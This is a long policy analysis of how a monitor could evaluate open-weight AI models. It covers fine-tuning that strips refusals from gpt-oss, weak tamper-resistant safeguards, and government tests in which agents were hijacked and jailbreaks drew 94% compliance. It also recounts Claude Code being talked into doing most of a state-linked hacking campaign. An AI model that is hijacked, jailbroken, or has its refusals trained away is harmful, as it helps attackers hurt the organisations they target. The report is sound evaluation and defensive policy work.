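One reason is that there is no agreed standard procedure. Incentives are surely another. A developer that runs these tests pays for them and may get a result that weighs against release, while its competitors can publish without running any. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. *AI companies should be safety-testing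 the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, says that only OpenAI has committed to testing specially trained versions, and that there is limited evidence it has kept doing so. The companies that signed the Paris declaration acknowledged the risk that safeguards could be removed but did not promise such tests.

The expectation may be changing, including in China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests under hostile training as "a necessary step for open-weight release". The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. It also recommends that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training methods, model design, tools or form of release. The framework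 is not binding, but a monitor that asked Chinese developers for such results could now cite a document that a Chinese developer helped write.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, after delaying it for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, further with OpenAI's own best methods.

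The team produced one version whose refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on a general science test. They gave other versions further training in either biology or hacking, and the biology version also learned to use a web browser better.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

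| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench, on experiments that go wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

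Testing only the published files can greatly underestimate what a model can do after modification. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the questions requiring long written answers because it refused to respond. After the further training, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions. It still scored below the experts on debugging protocols.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the results further.

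For hacking, the team trained the model on capture-the-flag tasks at school and college level and kept the professional-level tasks for the final test. It also tested the model in five simulated computer networks. The altered model again did worse than o3, which OpenAI placed well below its "High" level for hacking. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability already available in open-weight models but did not advance it substantially, and it published the weights.

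#### How far the result can be trusted

OpenAI was testing its own product, and the decision to publish depended on the outcome, but it let outsiders criticise the work. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One of these was to check the ProtocolQA result more thoroughly, because this was the only one of the four biology tests on which the baseline had not been beaten.

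Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This doesn't undermine the decision to release gpt-oss, which would probably have stood out less against rivals altered in the same way. The omission is a bigger problem for a monitor, which needs to know how dangerous each public model can become but has a worst-case figure for only one.

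The effect of the training may not carry over to other models either. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, and the researchers expected targeted improvements rather than a large jump in general ability. A model that its developer had trained less could gain more from an attacker's further training. All the models in the comparison date from 2025, so their scores are very weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.

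A more general weakness of judging a model by how much it adds to what is already public is that small increases in risk compound, as Tse and colleagues warn. If ten successive releases each scored 4 points above the best open-weight model before them, every developer could truthfully call its own increase small, but the total would be 40 points. A monitor should therefore compare each worst-case result with a fixed danger threshold as well as with the latest rival models.

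### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Hostile training would matter less if developers could build hard-to-remove safeguards into the weights, but most don't try. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma or xAI's Grok 1.

Researchers have tried two main approaches. In one, they train a finished model to resist later changes or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Designers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. These figures are closer than they look because each step usually uses many examples, so 300 steps at 32 examples each would use 9,600. Even so, a monitor should not credit a safeguard until someone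 other than its designer has attacked it. Defences that resist one kind of alteration can also fail against another, and the more durable ones have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning seems to hide dangerous knowledge more than it removes it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

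The other approach removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the team filtered out documents related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing power that the training itself took. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of hostile training, compared with several hundred for the best defences added after training.

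The filter also removed many harmless documents. Losing some of these may be acceptable in a general-purpose model, but it would be a serious drawback in a model for biologists. The models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. Someone testing such a model without documents or web access would overestimate the safeguard, since an attacker could supply both.

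It is also unclear how much needing thousands of training steps would hinder an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be the main obstacle, but nobody has established how hard that is.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data and expected the model to be weaker in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology tests. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because about half of the material remained and the two models may have differed in other ways that hid an effect.

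How well filtering works probably depends on the danger. Casper and colleagues find it more promising for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. It may be least suited to hacking, because defending software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. The monitor could ask developers what they filtered, but it would still need to run every test.

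### Which versions to test

A monitor could evaluate every derivative or, as OpenAI did, test one version of each base model that has been deliberately altered to try to make it dangerous. The second method works because most people who make derivatives have less money, data and skill than the attacker the test imitates. If a well-equipped team tries hard to make a model dangerous and fails, a hobbyist who starts from the same weights will probably fail too.

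The difference in workload is very large. Suppose a company publishes five base models a year, and users add 200 derivatives of them a day, roughly the rate for Alibaba's Qwen family. Suppose also that a full evaluation of a derivative costs $50,000 and a worst-case experiment costs $1 million, the low end of the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. Each base model needs two worst-case experiments, one for biology and one for hacking. In the combined approach, the monitor also runs a short automatic test on every derivative and fully evaluates the one in a thousand that the test flags. These numbers are invented, except for the Qwen rate and the attacker's budget.

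| Approach | Full tests a year | Cost a year | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every derivative | 73,000 | $3.65 billion | Derivatives that nobody publishes, and those that people make later |
| Worst-case test of each base model | 10 | $10 million | Alterations better than the testers' own; which dangerous versions are actually on offer |
| Worst-case tests, plus short tests of derivatives | 83 | About $13.7 million, plus the short tests | Unpublished derivatives that go beyond the worst-case version; published ones that the short test fails to flag |

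The short tests need not cost much. Running 73,000 of them at 15 minutes each would keep about two servers busy all year. The worst-case experiments would be the main expense across the industry. The 37 families in RAND's review appeared over 16 months, or about 28 a year, so two experiments on each would cost about $56 million a year. A monitor could save most of that by starting with the models that do best in screening.

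Evaluating every derivative would give late and incomplete protection. It would miss any derivative that a criminal group keeps to itself. A worst-case test estimates what such a group could achieve starting from the same model. It also covers derivatives that don't exist yet, which gives governments and software makers more time to prepare.

A worst-case test can still underestimate what modified copies can do. The testers may miss the most effective form of training, and Casper and colleagues consider it far too expensive to try every possible attack. Someone may later write a better harness or collect better data. Companies with more computing power than the monitor build on other companies' weights, as several American developers have done with Chinese models. Some users also merge two base models that the monitor has only tested separately.

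Short tests of derivatives can catch some of these errors. If a derivative scores higher than the monitor's own worst-case version of its parent, the original estimate was too low. The monitor should then evaluate that derivative in full, treat it as a new base model and reconsider the parent's other descendants.

They also show when a danger has spread. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who cannot alter a model to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. A worst-case test estimates what the best-equipped group could make. But once that group, or a smaller professional team, publishes its altered model, ordinary users can download it. That publication would deserve a separate threat report, even if the monitor had warned about the base model months earlier.

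How much attention derivatives need depends on the worst-case result. If the altered base model stays far below the danger threshold, the monitor can mostly ignore derivatives, even those that refuse nothing, until one exceeds the worst-case estimate or someone finds a better method. If the altered model is above the threshold, the monitor should warn people immediately and keep the warning in place even if a hundred derivatives test clean. Derivatives need the closest watch when the base model falls just short of the threshold, because a modest improvement could push one over it.

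The monitor would have to guard its worst-case models closely, because they would be more dangerous than anything on the hubs and a thief would not have to pay to make them. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss and gave only an outline of how it trained them. An international body could keep each altered model at one laboratory, send the scores to its members and delete the weights once other testers had confirmed the result.

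Timing is harder to solve because a monitor, unlike OpenAI, usually can't test a model until its weights are public. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Releasing a model in stages would help. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners in controlled settings, then to more users and through a paid service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If developers included the monitor among those first partners and let it train the model further, they would learn the worst-case result while they could still withhold the weights.

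## Published evaluations and threat reports on released models

Most independent test results will appear after a model's release until developers routinely give outside testers early access. CAISI and AISI already publish evaluations of released models, and for many Chinese models little other evidence is available. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested other models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no matching count for American developers, so its figures can't be used to compare disclosure in the two countries.

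### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models, including GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

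CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could hijack an agent by giving it malicious instructions that conflict with the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details, all in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

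The hijacking result is more useful than the jailbreak result for an open-weight model. An attacker can remove the model's refusals anyway, but an honest company that builds an agent on the published files is exposed to hijacking for as long as it uses those files.

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period. A monitor could use such counts to decide how urgently to warn people.

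DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test, which made a faulty set-up unlikely.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for marking exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. This gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 13 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task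 half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The formula represents a model's ability as a single number, which hides large differences between subjects. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90%, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek V4 was trained on the public questions, or because PortBench tests a different kind of work, in which an agent must write whole programs.

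In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with an American model six months older. On hacking alone, it matched an American model four months older. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers put the request. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that required developing working attack code over many steps without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

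### AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts each at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

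A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

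UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. No one defends the simulated network, so it is easier to attack than a real one. On the other hand, AISI made little effort to elicit the models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

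In the study, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets past the step that usually stops it.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking. CAISI's results support this warning, since GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking. A government worried about biological weapons would learn very little from either hacking figure.

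### Kimi K3 in its first month

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July, so governments had an independent result while Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

The main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the American models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

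On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best American models had completed the attack six or seven times in ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

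The comparison with American models can mislead because the institutes switched off the closed models' outer filters to measure their full ability, while the public gets those models with the filters on. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model that blocks the request.

The institutes published nothing on biological weapons, loss of control or hijacking. They could not test an altered copy because the weights had not yet been released. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited their choice of tests, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. The institutes published no reply from Moonshot and no advice for software companies. They updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes, and they still describe the results as preliminary.

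Moonshot later released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 10 August, a private audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), covered some of the missing subjects, including refusals, honesty and knowledge with harmful uses. It compared Moonshot's own service with the published weights on another company's servers. But Moonshot's service used a filter and let the model reason before it answered, and the other set-up did neither, so it would be hard to tell why any results differed.

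CAISI published its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro about as quickly, on 1 May 2026, roughly a week after the model's release. It took longer with Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2, which it tested on more subjects than it did Kimi K3.

| Model | Released | Results published | Days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
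| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to carry out a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release. The assessment would cover weaknesses including jailbreaks and hijacking, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

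Three days is probably enough to screen a model but not to conclude whether it is dangerous. Hosting is one constraint, and MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reports that NIST has asked companies whether they could run open-weight models on CAISI's behalf. A monitor could publish a result within days, clearly labeled as preliminary, and set a date for the full result.

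### Whether a national tester can be fair

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and concluding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's staff could understandably be suspicious of the scores after those remarks.

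Journalists have raised the same doubt. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that CAISI's May 2026 chart shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones, while an index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap. CAISI uses private tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests to check. The Chinese editors who published the CNAS report were harsher about its American authors, telling readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that talk of threats served to justify suppressing China, as Huxiu shows.

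Some of CAISI's later findings favor Chinese models, which is hard to explain by simple bias. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model of similar ability, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its nearest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also rated GLM-5.2 as probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. AISI used its own set of hacking tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable to the American model Opus 4.6. AISI belongs to a close American ally, so the agreement won't persuade everyone, but it is evidence that CAISI's hacking score is sound.

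CAISI's choice of models to test is a bigger problem than its scores. Its evaluations of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI use American models only for comparison. Even if every score is right, a reader who sees only these evaluations will conclude that Chinese models are the ones to worry about. An international monitor should use a published screening rule to choose which models it tests, so that Amazon's Ergo gets the same treatment as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

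Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing such systems depends on the kind of technical credibility AISI has built. A monitor would earn that credibility fastest by publishing an unwelcome result about a model from one of its members.

### What developers report about misuse

Evaluations show what a model could do. The developer of a closed model can also see how customers use it, because every request passes through the developer's servers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they find, and each company counts something different.

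Google and OpenAI count misuse of their models differently. Google counts hacking groups, and *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reported that groups linked to governments in more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini model, mostly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI counts networks of accounts that work together. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 of these networks since February 2024, or about two a month, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Both companies' totals depend on how hard they look for misuse, and a developer with no investigators would report none.

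Anthropic's best-known report, from November 2025, describes one operation in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified victims, and told the public about two months after the discovery.

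Only Anthropic could have written most of that report, because it had the attackers' requests in order. It could see which steps the humans took themselves and that they persuaded the model to help by claiming to work for a security company. An outside evaluator could have found that the model was capable of such an attack, but not that anyone had carried one out. The public could not verify much of the report, because it gave other defenders no server addresses or similar traces to look for.

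Nobody has such records for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Officials have little chance of tracking criminal use if they struggle to track businesses that have no reason to hide theirs.

Investigators discover misuse of an open-weight model mainly when it leaves traces elsewhere. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face's servers to write commands, then ran them on the infected computer. Investigators learned this by examining the malware. Hugging Face could in principle also have spotted the requests, which went through its service. If the hackers had instead used the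 model on their own machine to write the malware, the finished program might not have contained evidence that a model was involved.

Published reports of misuse make closed models look worse than open-weight models because developers of closed models have more to report. A monitor should not rank models by the number of reported cases. It could improve the evidence by asking companies that host open-weight models to report misuse in the same categories as developers of closed models, and by asking police and security firms to record which model, if any, they find on an attacker's computer.

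### Who should hear first

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues proposed a way to report evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. They designed it for the United States and based it on how researchers report software flaws. A finder, such as a developer or an outside evaluator, would send the evidence to a coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator would check the reports and forward the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on the danger. The defenders would study the ability further and prepare a response.

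The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible, and the public isn't one of the three parties. The finder of a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer first, then tells the public once a repair is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. There is no equivalent point for telling the public about a model's dangerous ability. The developer of a closed model can block requests that use the ability, but for an open-weight model, other people have to make the repairs in their own software, laboratories and laws.

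A 90-day deadline would also be far too long. If AISI and CAISI had kept their findings on Kimi K3 private for 90 days, the public would have learned of them on 21 October, 86 days after the weights became available for anyone to download.

An international monitor could keep O'Brien and colleagues' three parties and add dates, roughly as follows.

1. On the day testers confirm a result, they tell the developer. If the weights are not yet public, they ask it to wait.
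2. The same day, the coordinator tells the manufacturers of any product the model can break into, with the full technical detail.
3. Within a few days, it sends member governments and model hubs a summary of the danger and the fingerprints of the files, but not the attack method.
4. It publishes a threat report when the repairs are ready or after about two weeks, whichever is sooner. If attackers are already using the ability, it publishes at once.
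5. It releases the technical detail months later, or never for biological and chemical weapons.

Manufacturers should be told about a flaw before governments are, because some governments collect unrepaired flaws to use for spying. A body that sent a working attack to thirty states would be arming some of them. The two weeks in step 4 are a guess, and some products take much longer to repair. But once a model is free to download, attackers can use it to search for the same flaw, so keeping the flaw secret quickly becomes less useful.

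### What a threat report should contain

The autumn's reports on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August 2026, are hard to compare because they lack a common format. The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, compared with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra in a different set. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months. All three results appear in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. By Anthropic's figures the model is almost as dangerous as the best closed models, but by Irregular's it is far behind, so a security manager reading the article could not tell which view to act on.

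A comparable report would need at least seven fields.

| Field | What it should state | How existing reports handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Publisher, file fingerprints, any compression, who ran it | CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested a compressed version on its own servers |
| Test settings | Tasks, test harness, token limits, which safeguards were on | CAISI and AISI give most of these |
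| Result with uncertainty | Score, margin of error, number of attempts | GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 |
| Severity | What harm a user could do, and with how much skill and money | AISI and CAISI described the kind of network Kimi K3 could attack |
| Confidence | How sure the testers are, and why | CAISI writes "probably" for some judgements; the Kimi K3 results are preliminary |
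| Advised action | Who should do what, and by when | Missing for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 |
| Developer's reply | Its answer to the findings, or the date it was asked | CAISI quotes Z.AI's earlier claims about GLM-5.2 but no reply |

Severity and confidence need separate fields because readers easily confuse them. AISI and CAISI can be sure that Kimi K3 can complete the simulated attack, since it did so once, but much less sure how often it would succeed or how it would do against a defended network. A single label such as "moderate risk" would not show which part is uncertain.

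Even careful testers can publish inconsistent results. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment 15 days later, and neither text explains the change. A version number for the test harness would probably have explained it. Reports also need version numbers. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.AI's market value on 17 July, so either the date is wrong or someone revised the text later.

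Of the seven fields, the advised action would most help a reader without technical staff. It has to name particular people, as in "Browser makers should repair these three flaws" rather than "users should exercise caution." The format that the Paris declaration's signatories promised for their shared repository could include all seven fields, though advice and replies go beyond the protocols and test results it lists.

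### Whether a warning advertises the model

Criminals can use threat reports to choose which free model to download. In July, for example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking and that it had refused none of the attack-development tasks.

For hacking, this drawback is probably small. Developers advertise their models' programming skills, and public benchmarks rank them within days. An attacker can also check a model's work by running the code and seeing whether it breaks in. An official score adds little to what an attacker could learn in an afternoon. Defenders such as hospitals and water companies gain much more from it, since they don't routinely test models themselves.

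Someone without training who asks a model how to grow a virus can't quickly tell whether the instructions would work. If a respected laboratory announces that the model's advice is accurate, that person learns that the instructions can be trusted. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 avoids this problem, apparently by design. Using private questions, CAISI measured and published how often the model answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but did not assess whether the answers were correct.

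A monitor would have to follow the same publication rule for every model. If it normally published biology scores and withheld only the alarming ones, people would guess why a score was missing. It could, for example, always publish hacking results in full and always send the accuracy of biological answers to governments alone. The public would then have to trust the monitor's biology findings without seeing them, which is a serious drawback for a body that needs to show it is fair.

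A warning about a model can also deter people who would use it for defence. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model. A report advising every company to avoid such models would have deprived those defenders of a tool, and the attackers would have ignored it. The advice should therefore depend on the danger the report describes. A company can reduce the risk of hijacking by choosing another model, but if the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack it, the company has to repair its own systems, whichever model it uses.

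## Restricting access: cases and their effects

If testing finds that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, warning the public does little good, and governments will want to limit who can get the model. Regulators and companies have restricted several AI services since 2025, in one case within a day of a government order. Nearly all of these restrictions applied to closed models or apps, so there is much less evidence about restricting open-weight models.

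### The range of measures

The table lists six kinds of restriction, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Who can impose it | Whom it reaches | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Developer or hub; a public body can publish its own warning | People who read the model's page | Yes, within minutes |
| Identity check | Developer of a closed model; hub, for downloads | New users who can't get a copy elsewhere | Yes |
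| Removal from hubs, or suspension of a closed service | Hub or developer, sometimes on a government's order | New downloaders from that hub; every user of a closed service | Yes, if the hub or developer keeps the files |
| Refusal by cloud hosts | Cloud companies, or a government with authority over them | People who need rented servers | Yes, though customers may have moved |
| Ban on commercial use | Legislature, or a regulator with that power | Companies with offices, customers and auditors | Yes, but changing a law can take years |
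| Criminal ban | Legislature | Anyone in the country whom the police can identify | The law, yes; time in prison, no |

A more severe measure doesn't necessarily stop more people. Hubs check the identity of downloaders through gating, which requires users to log in, give a name and accept conditions before they can get the files. Gating restricts access only until somebody passes the files on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

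Removing a model from one site can leave copies available elsewhere. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board. Copies stayed available through the Internet Archive.

Refusal by cloud hosts matters more for larger models. Amazon's Ergo takes up about 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight. Running it at home would take about 18 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would rent servers instead. A cloud company can easily stop offering a model that it hosts itself, but stopping customers from uploading the files to a rented server would be much harder because the company would have to inspect what they run.

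A ban on commercial use would mostly affect companies with lawful purposes. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run some of their services on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60–90% less than American alternatives, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Coinbase's chief executive said switching had helped the company cut its AI spending nearly in half. Such companies would probably obey a ban and pass the higher costs on to their customers.

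Severe bans are easier to justify for tools with no lawful use. In February 2025, the UK government proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The EU has banned systems that generate such images, or sexual images of people without their consent, since 2 December 2026. It punishes breaches with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A ban is harder to justify for a general-purpose model that can also write attack code, because it would take away all the model's other uses.

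### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek about its handling of personal data on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that European data law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. On 30 January the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), lists among its reasons the storage of data in China, a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of a representative in the EU.

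On the day of its order, the authority found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website was still open and registered users could log in. Removing the app had therefore done little to stop existing users.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach, recommending a suspension that DeepSeek accepted (Fortune, *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores*, 2025). The app was removed from the Korean versions of both app stores on the evening of 15 February (PBS, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The regulator could only advise these users to be careful (The Korea Times, 2025). Koreans with an overseas store account could still download the app (The Korea Daily, *Korea suspends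 DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*).

The Korean commission later found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, according to The Sun, after Korean downloads had stopped for about ten weeks. The suspension succeeded in changing the company's behaviour, since DeepSeek addressed the regulator's complaints about transparency in order to return.

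Restricting DeepSeek's app in Italy and Korea would not have worked against a dangerous ability, because the model's weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout. Both regulators had acted on data protection grounds, which don't extend to the weights, since someone who runs the model on their own computer sends DeepSeek no personal data. If the model had been able to design malware, a criminal in either country could still have downloaded it and used it for that, losing only the convenience of the app.

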